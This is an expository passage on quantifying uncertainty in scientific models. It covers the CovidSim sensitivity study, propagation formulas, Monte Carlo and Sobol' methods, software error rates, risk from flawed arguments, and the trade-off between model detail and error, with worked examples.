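Edeling and colleagues carried out one of the most thorough tests of uncertain parameters in an epidemic model. They tested CovidSim, which produced the forecasts Imperial College published in March 2020 as Report 9. The model places simulated people on a map according to population density and lets them meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Many of its 940 inputs, such as those for vaccines, had no role in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues examined 60 inputs. For the final analysis, they varied the 19 that had mattered in earlier trials, giving each a range and treating all values within it as equally likely.

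Trying just three values of each of the 19 inputs in every combination would have taken more than a billion runs. The number fell to 3,000 for each of two scenarios with a method that starts from central values and adds runs for the inputs that change the output most. In both scenarios, patients isolated themselves, their households went into quarantine, and the government closed schools and universities and imposed social distancing when new intensive care cases rose above a weekly limit. In the first scenario, R0 was 2.4, and closures and distancing began above 60 cases a week and ended below 15. In the second, R0 was 2.6, and they began above 400 cases and ended below 300.

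For the first scenario, Report 9 gave a total of 8,700 deaths. The mean forecast of Edeling and colleagues was almost double that, and some unlikely outcomes were five to six times as high. Report 9's figure lay near the lower end of the middle 68 percent of outcomes, so roughly five out of six outcomes were worse. In the second scenario, a single run with the original values reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible values reached that number in less than 200 days.

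The choice of ranges may explain part of the increase in the mean. CovidSim's default delay before a patient isolated was 1 day, but the range ran from 0.5 to 3.5 days, with a midpoint of 2. Other ranges worked in the opposite direction. By default, 50 percent of households complied with quarantine, and the range ran from 50 to 90 percent. The higher mean therefore depends on the team's judgement about plausible values as well as on how CovidSim responds to them.

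Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: the time between catching the disease and becoming infectious, the delay before patients isolated, and the effect of social distancing on contacts. Doctors can estimate the first from patients. The other two depend on how people respond to measures, so in March 2020 modellers largely had to guess them. Changing only the random numbers that determine who infects whom made much less difference.

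To measure how much CovidSim amplified uncertainty, Edeling and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each input, and of the predicted deaths, by its mean. This relative spread averaged 0.195 for the inputs. For deaths it was 0.61 in the first scenario, about three times as large, and 0.39 in the second, about twice as large. These ratios compare the spread in deaths when all 19 inputs vary together with the average spread of a single input, so they do not mean that a 10 percent error in one input would change the forecast by 20 or 30 percent.

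Even the widened range missed the observed deaths. The first scenario gave far too few deaths, so the team chose a second with the highest mortality of the comparable forecasts in Report 9. It came closer, but its range still did not cover the British figures well, and in both scenarios the epidemic started too slowly. A third set of runs, with the intensive care limits estimated from hospital data, did no better.

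Edeling and colleagues varied only CovidSim's parameters, so more runs of the same kind would not have captured the uncertainty in its equations or the scenario, which were held fixed. CovidSim did not explicitly represent infections in hospitals and care homes, which made up a significant part of the spread in Britain. The scenario included the start of the epidemic and R0, so each set of 3,000 runs used a single value of R0, either 2.4 or 2.6, although the evidence from January was compatible with anything from 2.1 to 4.6.

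Edeling and colleagues suggest that adjusting R0 and the start of the epidemic would bring the forecasts closer to the observed deaths. An earlier start is probably right. But raising R0 until the deaths match could also hide the model's omission of care homes. The model would then count some care home deaths as the result of infections in schools, workplaces and households, and might overestimate how many lives a government could save by closing schools.

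Edeling and colleagues stress that Report 9 never claimed that its parameters would match the deaths of the coming months, so the mismatch does not make it a failed prediction of the death count. Its main message was that Britain would need several measures at once, and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Peter Coveney, who led the CovidSim study, said that the study's findings were "not a reason to disregard modelling" (*Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, a 2020 press release from CWI, the Dutch institute that took part). Doubling a forecast of 8,700 deaths does not weaken the case for acting, but it matters a great deal to an official deciding how many intensive care beds to prepare.

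## How the uncertainties combine in a model's output

Most outputs depend on several uncertain inputs. The uncertainty of an output depends on how strongly the output responds to each input and on whether the errors in the inputs are related.

### The propagation formula

For small errors, modellers can use a standard formula. Suppose a model calculates an output y from inputs x₁ to x_n, whose standard deviations are σ₁ to σ_n. Let sᵢ be the change in y for each unit of change in xᵢ while the other inputs stay fixed (in calculus, the partial derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ). Then:

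var(y) ≈ Σ sᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ sᵢsⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum has a term for every input, and the second has a term for every pair of inputs. The covariance of a pair is its correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the second sum is zero when all the errors are independent. Mathematicians call the formula first-order because it treats the model as a straight line near the central values of the inputs.

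Independent errors partly cancel in a total. Suppose a country adds up the cases from 100 regions, each with 100 cases and a standard deviation of 20. If the regions' errors are independent, the total of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 200, or 2 percent. If all the regions make the same error, the standard deviation is 2,000, or 20 percent. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of any two regions raises the standard deviation from 200 to 660, because there are 4,950 pairs. This is why drawing each country's value separately mattered in the simulations of irrigation's share of water use.

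Related errors can also cancel. In the SIR model, the early growth rate is β − γ and R0 is β/γ. Suppose β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The formula gives:

| Correlation between the errors in β and γ | Standard deviation of the growth rate | Standard deviation of R0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.039 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.43 |

When the errors in the transmission rate β and the recovery rate γ go in the same direction, they nearly cancel in the difference β − γ. Calibrating the model to early case counts makes the errors positively correlated, because the counts determine β − γ much more precisely than they determine either parameter. A modeller who then treats the two parameters as independent will overstate the uncertainty in next week's cases.

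The formula fails when the model bends sharply within the range of the inputs. For example, suppose a crop yields most with 600 mm of rain. The slope at that point is zero, so according to the formula, uncertainty about the rain adds no uncertainty to the yield, even though a wetter or drier year would reduce the harvest.

The formula for combining uncertainties also fails near a threshold. In a region with 10 infected arrivals per generation, the number of cases settles at 10/(1 − R), where R is the number of people each case infects. If R is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula for combining uncertainties gives 50 cases with a standard deviation of 25. But an R of 0.9, one standard deviation higher, would mean 100 cases, and there is a 2 percent chance that R is above 1, in which case the number of cases never settles.

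### A forecast of infections

Suppose an epidemiologist forecasts infections from the number of reported cases:

infections after t days = (reported cases/share detected) × e^(rt)

There are 1,000 reported cases, and tests detect about 20 percent of infections, so about 5,000 people are infected now. The logarithm of the share detected has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the share could plausibly be from 9 to 44 percent. The growth rate r is 0.20 per day with a standard deviation of 0.03, and its error is independent of the error in the share detected.

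Taking logarithms turns the forecast into a sum, for which the propagation formula is exact. The variance of the logarithm of infections is therefore 0.4² + (0.03t)². The first term stays the same while the second grows with the square of the time, so the uncertainty about growth eventually dominates:

| Days ahead | Central forecast | 95 percent range | Factor either way | Part of the variance due to r |
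|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20,000 | 8,400 to 49,000 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 14 | 82,000 | 26,000 to 256,000 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 28 | 1.35 million | 220,000 to 8.4 million | 6.2 | 82% |

If the epidemiologist applied the propagation formula without taking logarithms, the 28-day range would run from −1.1 million to 3.8 million. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is less than half the correct one.

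Even the correct range depends on infections continuing to grow exponentially. In a country of ten million people, growth would slow long before 8.4 million were infected, because there would be fewer people left to infect.

### Monte Carlo propagation

Few models become a simple sum when the modeller takes logarithms. For the rest, modellers usually use the Monte Carlo method, which replaces the formula with many random trials.

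1. The modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, and specifies which inputs are correlated.
2. A computer draws one value of every input at random from these distributions.
3. It runs the model with those values and stores the output.
4. It repeats the draw and the run thousands of times.
5. The modeller sorts the outputs and reports, for instance, the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

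In the 28-day forecast, one draw might combine a detected share of 15 percent with a growth rate of 0.23, which gives 4.2 million infections. Another might combine 30 percent with 0.17, which gives 390,000. With enough draws, the method reproduces the range from 220,000 to 8.4 million.

The distribution of outputs is also lopsided. Half of the runs give fewer than 1.35 million infections, but the average is 2.1 million because a few runs give very high numbers. About two-thirds of the runs are below the average, so the modeller should tell users whether a "central" forecast is the middle value or the average.

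The Monte Carlo method works for strongly nonlinear models and models with thresholds. Its random error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, however many inputs there are. With 10,000 runs, the typical error in the average is 1 percent of the standard deviation of the outputs. More runs reduce this error, but they don't correct a wrong input distribution or a correlation that the modeller left out.

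### Which input matters most

A modeller who wants to reduce the uncertainty needs to know where it comes from. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' devised a measure of each input's share of the output's variance. For an input xᵢ, the first-order Sobol' index is:

Sᵢ = var(average of y for a given xᵢ)/var(y)

To find the index of the growth rate r, the modeller could fix r at one value, average the forecast over all plausible detection shares, and repeat for many values of r. If the averages vary nearly as much as the forecasts, r accounts for most of the variance.

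Running the model in pairs requires much less computation.

1. The computer draws a growth rate and a detection share at random and runs the model.
2. It keeps the growth rate, draws a new detection share and runs the model again.
3. It repeats both steps thousands of times with new growth rates.
4. The modeller calculates the correlation between the first and second outputs of the pairs. This correlation is the Sobol' index of r.

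If only the growth rate mattered, both runs in a pair would give the same number and the correlation would be 1. If it had no effect, the outputs would be unrelated and the correlation would be about 0. The method requires the inputs to be independent.

For the logarithm of infections after 28 days, the indices are 82 percent for growth and 18 percent for detection. For the number of infections, they are 74 and 13 percent. The remaining 13 percent comes from an interaction between the two, because fast growth adds more infections when the starting number is high. Modellers also calculate a total index for each input, which includes its interactions. The total indices are 87 percent for growth and 26 percent for detection, and they add up to more than 100 percent because both include the same interaction. In models with many inputs, interactions can matter much more.

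The indices help researchers choose what to study. Suppose an antibody survey, which shows who has already been infected, halves the uncertainty about detection. The seven-day range then narrows from a factor of 2.4 to 1.8, but the 28-day range narrows only from 6.2 to 5.4. Halving the uncertainty about r instead would narrow the 28-day range to a factor of 3.1.

In some worst-case calculations, reducing a minor uncertainty does not improve the result. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) considers a modeller who knows only the average output and the most that each input can change it. Suppose one input can change the output by up to 10 and another by up to 3. The chance that the output exceeds its average by 5 or more could be as high as 50 percent, and that limit would be the same if the modeller knew the second input exactly. A minor input does add to the output's standard deviation,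 but often very little. For example, independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 3 add up to an error with a standard deviation of 10.4.

Sobol' indices depend on the ranges the modeller chooses, and an input that the modeller holds fixed has an index of zero however uncertain it is. For example, R0 could not rank among the important inputs in the CovidSim study because each set of runs used a single value for it.

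### One data error that enters twice

The forecast of infections treats the errors in detection and growth as independent, but they can have the same cause. Suppose the epidemiologist estimated r from the last 14 days of case reports, and in that time the share of infections that tests detect doubled from 20 to 40 percent without anyone noticing. As in the earlier example of expanding testing, the doubling adds about 0.05 per day to the growth of reported cases, so infections are growing at 0.15 per day, not the estimated 0.20. After 28 days, the error in growth alone makes the forecast 4 times too high.

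If the epidemiologist also uses the old detection rate of 20 percent to estimate the starting level, the forecast starts from 5,000 infections when there are really 2,500. The forecast for 28 days later is then 1.35 million infections, with a 95 percent range that starts at 220,000. With the new detection rate, the country will have about 170,000 infections by then, so the forecast is 8 times too high.

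The growth rate and the logarithm of the share detected are each wrong by about 1.7 standard deviations, so both true values are inside their 95 percent ranges. The forecast misses because both errors shift it in the same direction. Its range was too narrow because the calculation had no covariance term for a shared cause.

The epidemiologist could have added the change in detection as a third uncertain input, which affects both the starting level and the growth rate. If its 95 percent range runs from a halving to a doubling, the 28-day forecast is uncertain by a factor of 16 either way. Two independent errors of the same sizes would give a factor of 11. The wider range, from about 85,000 to 21 million, includes the right answer but is too wide to plan with. Its width is a reason to collect records of who was tested, and when, before refining the rest of the model.

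### Adding the uncertainty about equations

When several models are plausible, the spread of each model's results leaves out the disagreement between models. The law of total variance adds the two together:

total variance = average variance within models + variance between their means

Suppose two equally plausible models predict how many intensive care beds a hospital will need. One predicts a mean of 40 and the other 80, each with a standard deviation of 10. The average variance within the models is 100. The overall mean is 60, and each model's mean is 20 away from it, so the variance between the models is 400. The total variance is therefore 500, which gives a standard deviation of about 22, whereas an analyst who used only one of the models would report 10.

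The larger standard deviation represents the uncertainty better, but a user could misread it. Given a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 22, a user might conclude that 60 beds is the most likely need, when that number is fairly unlikely under both models. Sixty beds would almost certainly be enough under the first model and too few under the second. Smith, Wilby and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty*, warn that the average of many models can hide results that fall into separate groups.

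### The uncertainty cascade

In many studies, the output of one model becomes the input of the next. To estimate how climate change will affect a river, for example, researchers feed assumptions about future emissions into a global climate model. They refine the results with a regional model, correct known biases and pass the simulated rainfall to a hydrological model.

Researchers use the term "uncertainty cascade" for the way uncertainty passes down such a chain. Smith and colleagues trace the idea to the "Uncertainty Explosion", a diagram the climate scientist Stephen Schneider published in 1983. Wilby and Dessai's *Robust adaptation to climate change* (2010) drew it as a pyramid that widens from future society at the top to local decisions at the bottom.

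According to *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020), uncertainties "typically build up" along a chain of models. *Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy* (2015) makes the stronger claim that uncertainty in earlier models "inevitably" produces greater uncertainty in later ones. The propagation formula does not support the stronger claim. For two models in a row whose errors are independent, it gives:

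variance of the later output ≈ s² × variance of the earlier output + variance that the later model adds

Here s is how strongly the later output responds to the earlier one. If s is small and the later model adds little uncertainty, the range narrows. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), a paper on software that reconstructs particle paths, splits the variance of a chain in a similar way. It describes how hard the terms are to calculate for realistic chains of deep-learning models.

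The outputs along a chain often have different units, such as degrees and metres, so it makes more sense to compare their relative spread. In an SIR epidemic, the share of people eventually infected depends on R0. The January 2020 range for R0 runs from 2.1 to 4.6, a factor of 2.2. The matching shares are 82 and 99 percent, a factor of only 1.2, because once R0 is well above 1, most people catch the disease whatever the exact value of R0. The relative range narrows at this link, whereas the exponential widened it in the forecast of infections.

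How modellers combine the links also affects the final range. Suppose an estimate is the product of four quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way at the 95 percent level. A modeller who multiplies the extremes will report a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent range for the product is only a factor of 4 either way, because the chance that all four quantities are above their upper limits is about one in 2.6 million. If all four errors have the same cause, the factor of 16 is correct.

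Carrying the extremes forward can still be reasonable when failure would be catastrophic. Smith and colleagues give the example of Quebec, which requires dams to withstand a 10,000-year flood or the largest flood thought possible, depending on the type of dam.

A range may also widen simply because researchers try more options. Refsgaard, Sonnenborg and colleagues describe a Canadian study of streamflow with two emission scenarios, five global climate models, five starting conditions, four methods of refining the results, three hydrological models and ten sets of parameters. These allow 6,000 combinations. Using only one climate model would give a narrower range, but the climate would be just as uncertain.

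*Climate change impacts on groundwater hydrology* (Refsgaard, Sonnenborg and colleagues, 2016) compares the sources of uncertainty in a number of Danish studies. For streamflow and groundwater levels, the largest source was the climate models, which come near the start of the chain of models. For the area from which a group of wells draws its water, the largest source was the description of the geology, and the differences between climate models hardly mattered. The largest source of uncertainty in the same chain can therefore depend on the question. Refsgaard and colleagues knew of no study that had measured every source in the chain, so this ranking covers only the sources that researchers have compared.

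The same error can affect one output of a model more than another. *Propagation of hydro-meteorological uncertainty in a model cascade framework to inundation prediction* (Rodríguez-Rincón, Pedrozo-Acuña and Breña-Naranjo, 2015) reconstructs the November 2009 flood of the Tonalá River in Mexico with a weather model, a model of runoff and a model of the flooded area. Uncertainty about rain and runoff affected the depth of the water more than the area it covered, because extra water in a valley that is already full mostly makes the flood deeper.

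Checking one model's output against measurements before passing it to the next can also reduce the uncertainty that builds up along a chain of models. Rodríguez-Rincón and colleagues ran 23 versions of the weather model, compared them with rain gauges and passed only those that matched well to the next model. Ten of the 23 did no better than the average of the observations. But the study reconstructed a past flood, and a forecaster could not have discarded those ten because the rain would not yet have fallen.

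### Errors in the software

Computer code can also introduce errors into a chain of calculations. The best-known test comes from the oil industry, where companies send sound waves into the seabed and use software to turn the echoes into a picture of the rock. Commercial rivals had written their own packages in Fortran from the same or similar published specifications. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) gave nine of these packages the same data and parameters. The results diverged by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code.

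Hatton (1997) describes the test in more detail in *The T-Experiments*. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every parameter, and the researchers compared the data at 14 points. After the first step, which only converts the data to another format, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 percent. The spread in their results was about 8 percent by the fourth point and 30 to 100 percent after the heaviest calculations. A step that compresses the data reduced the spread to about 20 percent, but it was back to around 100 percent by the time a geologist would look at the picture.

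The computers were not the main cause. Results from a single package run on different machines agreed to four significant figures, while results from the nine packages agreed to only about one. Several times, Hatton reported a discrepancy to a package's developers. Each time, they found a fault in the code, and correcting it removed the discrepancy.

The differences also tended to follow the pattern of the data rather than being random, so a geologist could mistake them for real features of the rock and have a 20-million-dollar well drilled in the wrong place. Averaging the packages' results would not reliably remove these errors.

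The experiment is now more than thirty years old and covers one industry. In *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, written almost two decades after it, Hatton argued that its lessons were as valid as ever, because people still used Fortran and similar methods of testing, and "software engineers haven't changed". This is an argument from similarity, without a new measurement. Testing tools and access to source code have improved since 1994, and the rate of 1 percent per 4,000 lines depends on what the lines do. The rate is therefore not a sound basis for estimating the error in CovidSim, which has about 15,000 lines, or in a global climate model, which averages 500,000 according to Puy and Saltelli.

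The general finding is less dated. Professionals who follow the same specification can produce programs that disagree badly, and their usual tests may not reveal the disagreement. Comparing independently written programs can find the faults responsible, though Hatton acknowledges that programmers working separately sometimes make mistakes that cause the same failures. Agreement between two programs is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the code is right.

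*Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results* (Soergel, 2015) estimates how often software errors spoil a result. It calculates the expected number of harmful errors in a run by multiplying the number of lines of code by the share that the computer executes, the number of errors per line, the chance that an error noticeably changes the result, and the chance that the wrong result looks plausible. For a typical analysis in biology, Soergel assumes 100,000 lines, 20 percent of them executed, 10 errors per 1,000 lines, and 10 percent for each of the two chances, which gives two harmful errors per run. For a short, carefully tested program, the estimate is 0.05.

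Soergel expects two errors and concludes that a wrong result is practically certain. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻², or 86 percent. But the inputs matter more than this correction, and Soergel admits they are guesses. The more useful point is that software errors usually make a result inaccurate, not just imprecise. For example, if a program matches each patient with the next patient's test result, every row is wrong, and a larger sample does not help.

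### When the chance of a flaw outweighs the calculated risk

Undetected flaws matter most when the calculated probability is tiny. In *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), three researchers at Oxford point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

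P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹), but there is a one in a thousand (10⁻³) chance that its model is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Calculating the 10⁻⁹ more exactly would not noticeably change the total.

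If a model estimates a risk at 10⁻⁹, a flaw in the model could mean that the true risk is much higher, but the risk has almost no room to fall. For a moderate risk, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, and adjusting for possible flaws matters much less. If a model gives a 10 percent chance that a hospital will run out of beds, a 10⁻³ chance that the model is wrong can raise this to 10.1 percent at most.

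Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about the heat from radioactive decay. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 a Mars probe was lost because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

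Their figure of 10⁻³ for a flawed argument has some support. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract 1 to 10 in every 1,000 if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading journals do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. But physicists checking the safety of an experiment may be more careful than the average author.

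Ord and colleagues apply the argument to particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth by creating dangerous particles or black holes. One analysis for an American accelerator put the risk from such particles below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and people could only have observed a planet that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the accelerator had run for five years. Their corrected limit was 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original, so a flaw in an argument does not necessarily mean the risk is higher.

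The weakest number in the calculation is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest to estimate. If it were 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³, the total would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the one in a million figure is an illustration, not a measured risk. Their argument does establish that nobody should accept a figure such as 10⁻⁹ without asking how likely the model is to be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the courts, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. When the stated probability is that low, nearly all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw in the safety assessment.

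A second, independent argument can reduce the risk that remains. If two arguments each have a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed, there is a 10⁻⁶ chance that both are flawed, and the total in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The safety study for the Geneva collider used three arguments. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should still keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced similar ones without harming the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The reduction in risk depends on the arguments failing for different reasons, just as a second computer program is a useful check only if its programmers have not made the same mistake.

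## Why a more detailed model can be less certain

Modellers often respond to an uncertain forecast by adding processes they had left out. Epidemic models have grown in this way from the two parameters of the SIR model to the 940 inputs of CovidSim. Each addition may correct an error, but it also adds numbers that somebody has to estimate, so the new forecast can be less certain than the old one.

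### Levins's trade-off

Levins considered what would happen if a biologist tried to represent everything in a model (*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, 1966). A faithful model of several species that compete and evolve in a changing environment might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and nobody would have understood the solution.

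Biologists therefore simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure the few things that affect one kind of fish in the short term, and their precise predictions apply only to that case. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism, using general equations that leave out time lags and crowding. Levins preferred to give up precision, by assuming only that a curve rises or falls without specifying its formula. This produces rough predictions, such as that some quantity will be larger in the tropics than in temperate regions.

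Even a rough prediction may depend on an arbitrary simplification. In a standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. If K fluctuates, a higher r lowers the average population, because the population falls faster when conditions worsen. But the result can reverse if predators remove a constant fraction p of the population. When K is steady, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so with K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the results they share.

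Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the three aims need not conflict. Plutynski (2006) sets out their argument in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*. They call a model more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it includes more variables known to have an effect, and precise if it predicts single values. A model of population growth that includes crowding contains the model without it as a special case, in which crowding has no effect. The model with crowding is therefore at least as general as the one without, and more realistic.

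In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) argued that a poor model can improve in generality, realism and precision at once, but that a good one reaches a point where any further gain in one reduces another. Otherwise modellers would have no reason to stop adding terms. Detail can even make a model less realistic. A modeller can reasonably state that plants need nutrients, but replacing "nutrients" with "zinc and magnesium" implies that nitrogen and phosphorus matter less.

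Plutynski seems right to read the trade-off as a practical limit, not a law of logic. Orzack and Sober's example shows that logic does not force a modeller to choose. But someone still has to estimate how strong the effect of crowding is, and a bad estimate may make the larger model predict worse than the smaller one.

### O'Neill's conjecture

The ecologist Robert O'Neill conjectured that a model's total error may be lowest at some intermediate level of detail, as *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (Saltelli, 2017) explains. A model that is too simple has a systematic error because it leaves out important features of the target system. Adding features reduces this error, but each one brings parameters whose own errors pass into the output.

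Suppose a simple model has an error of omission of 40 percent. Each process the modeller adds halves this error but brings one parameter, which adds an independent error to the output. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors:

| Processes added | Error of omission | Total if each parameter adds 5% | Total if each adds 10% | Total if each adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
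| 0 | 40% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20.6% | 22.4% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 12.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 10.3% | 20.2% | 40.1% |

With good data the modeller should add three processes, and with poor data only one.

Alonso had already made the same argument in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models*, a 1968 paper on urban planning. The paper compares a crude model with a perfect one that multiplies five measured quantities. If each quantity has an error of 10 percent, the perfect model is off by about 22 percent and the crude one by 30. In a country with poorer data, where each quantity has an error of 20 percent, the perfect model is off by about 45 percent and the crude one by 40, so the crude model is the better choice for a planner there.

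Alonso also suggested averaging several simple models, an idea borrowed from Levins. Suppose there are eight quantities, each with a 10 percent error, and four models that each multiply a different pair of them and have a further 40 percent error from what they leave out. If all the errors are independent, the average of the four models is off by about 21 percent (Alonso gives 23), compared with 28 percent for a perfect model that multiplies all eight quantities. But if the four models leave out the same thing, their average is still off by about 40 percent.

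These figures are invented, and the conjecture does not give the best level of detail for any real model. In ecology, Peters, Herrick and colleagues report that greater complexity does not always measurably reduce prediction errors. Statisticians face the same trade-off when they fit a curve to data. A curve with too few bends misses the pattern, and one with too many follows every point but predicts new ones badly. They can find the right number of bends by testing the curves on data they held back. Someone modelling the next thousand years of a nuclear waste store has no such data, so they cannot measure the error of omission.

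### Two effective dimensions

In 2022, Puy and colleagues proposed a way to judge added detail when there are no data to test a model against. They calculate two "effective dimensions" from the Sobol' indices, which divide the output's variance among the inputs and their interactions. They use these dimensions rather than a simple count of parameters because many parameters hardly affect the output.

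- **k_t** is the number of parameters that matter. A parameter counts if its total index, which includes its interactions, is above 5 percent.
- **k_s** is the highest order of interaction that matters. The modeller adds up the shares of variance due to single parameters, then pairs, then triplets and so on, until the sum reaches 99 percent. If it takes pairs to get there, k_s is 2.

Both thresholds are conventions. Puy and colleagues stopped at triplets because higher orders take a lot of computing. They recorded "4 or more" if the sum was still below 99 percent.

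In the earlier 28-day forecast of infections, growth and detection both had total indices well above 5 percent, so k_t is 2. Their interaction explained 13 percent of the variance, so k_s is also 2. When the output is the logarithm of infections, growth and detection did not interact, so k_s is 1. The effective dimensions therefore depend on which output is analysed.

Interactions arise when equations multiply uncertain parameters, and they can greatly increase the spread of the output. Suppose the parameters are independent and each has a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.5. The product of five such parameters has a ratio of 1.4, and the product of ten has a ratio of 2.9. With ten, the parameters' separate effects explain only 30 percent of the variance, and interactions explain the rest. If the modeller instead adds ten such parameters with equal means, the ratio falls to 0.16. More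 parameters can therefore make an output more or less certain, depending on how the equations combine them.

Puy and colleagues also measure uncertainty by this ratio, known as the coefficient of variation. They first used a standard test function, drawing its coefficients at random in a way that favoured interactions, and found that the ratio rose with both effective dimensions. To check that the result did not depend on one type of equation, they then wrote a program that generates models. For each parameter, the program picks one of 13 shapes, from straight lines to curves with several peaks, and multiplies some of these together to create interactions up to a chosen order.

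The program can create more than two million different models. Uncertainty in the output tended to rise with the number of parameters when the program allowed interactions of every order, but not necessarily when it allowed only lower orders. Even with the number of parameters fixed at 15, uncertainty rose as the program added higher-order interactions.

This is good evidence of a general tendency, but the program adds terms at random, whereas a hydrologist adds a process because it is likely to affect the river. The generated models also don't represent a real system, so they can't show whether extra detail makes a model more accurate.

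### Leaking nuclear waste

Puy and colleagues then calculated the effective dimensions at each stage of a model of leaking nuclear waste from a 1987 report for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Radioactive material escapes from the waste into a surrounding buffer, then into the rock and groundwater (the geosphere), and finally into the biosphere, where people and animals drink it in water from a well or stream. The model has 10 uncertain parameters and 11 constants.

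| Stage | Parameters that matter (k_t) | Highest order of interaction that matters (k_s) |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | 1 | 1 |
| Buffer | 2 | 2 |
| Geosphere | 5 | 4 or more |
| Biosphere | 6 | 4 or more |

Uncertainty grows at every stage, with the largest jump between the buffer and the geosphere. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer each year rather than the dose that people receive in the biosphere, because modellers can predict the release from the buffer with more confidence. American regulators limited the dose for the planned waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

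Such a limit on the radioactivity leaving the buffer would be easier to enforce, but to set it, a regulator would still need some idea of how much will reach a well. The uncertainty about rock and groundwater would then affect the choice of the limit instead of the forecast.

Yucca Mountain also shows that a narrow range can be badly wrong. According to Saltelli, modellers assumed for more than a decade that water seeped down to the level of the store at between 0.01 and 1 mm a year. In 1996 researchers published measurements of chlorine-36, an isotope from nuclear bomb tests, which implied a speed of about 3,000 mm a year. The assessment combined 13 models with 286 modules, but neither this detail nor a calculation of the output's variance could have revealed that the assumed range was thousands of times too low.

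### Three epidemic models

Puy and colleagues also compared three COVID-19 models built by other researchers. The simplest is an SIR model in which immunity wears off, the second adds vaccination, and the most detailed treats one dose and two doses separately. The highest order of interaction that mattered was 2 in the simplest model, 3 in the model with vaccination, and 4 or more for most groups of people in the most detailed one.

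Adding vaccination raised the effective dimensions but barely changed the uncertainty of the output. Treating the doses separately made the output clearly more uncertain, especially the number of infected people later in the simulation. In the irrigation study, by contrast, adding a choice of equation raised the effective dimensions only slightly but the uncertainty a great deal. Effective dimensions are therefore only a rough guide to an output's uncertainty.

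Puy and colleagues suggest using the simplest model to project infections and the model with vaccination to study the effects of vaccines. In their view, the extra detail about doses does not make the options clearer. But a minister deciding whether to delay second doses needs a model that includes them, even if its range is wide. In a country about to start vaccinating, the simplest model gives a range for an epidemic without vaccination.

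### The geometry of many parameters

*Mind the hubris* explains why a large model is hard to explore. Suppose each parameter can take any value between 0 and 1, and a modeller wants to try values 0.1 apart. One parameter needs about ten runs, two need 100, and ten need ten billion.

The possible combinations of values for two parameters form a square, those for three form a cube, and those for ten form a ten-dimensional cube. Puy and Saltelli imagine the largest circle or sphere that fits inside and call the remaining space the corners. The corners take up 21 percent of the square, nearly half of the cube, and 99.7 percent of the ten-dimensional cube.

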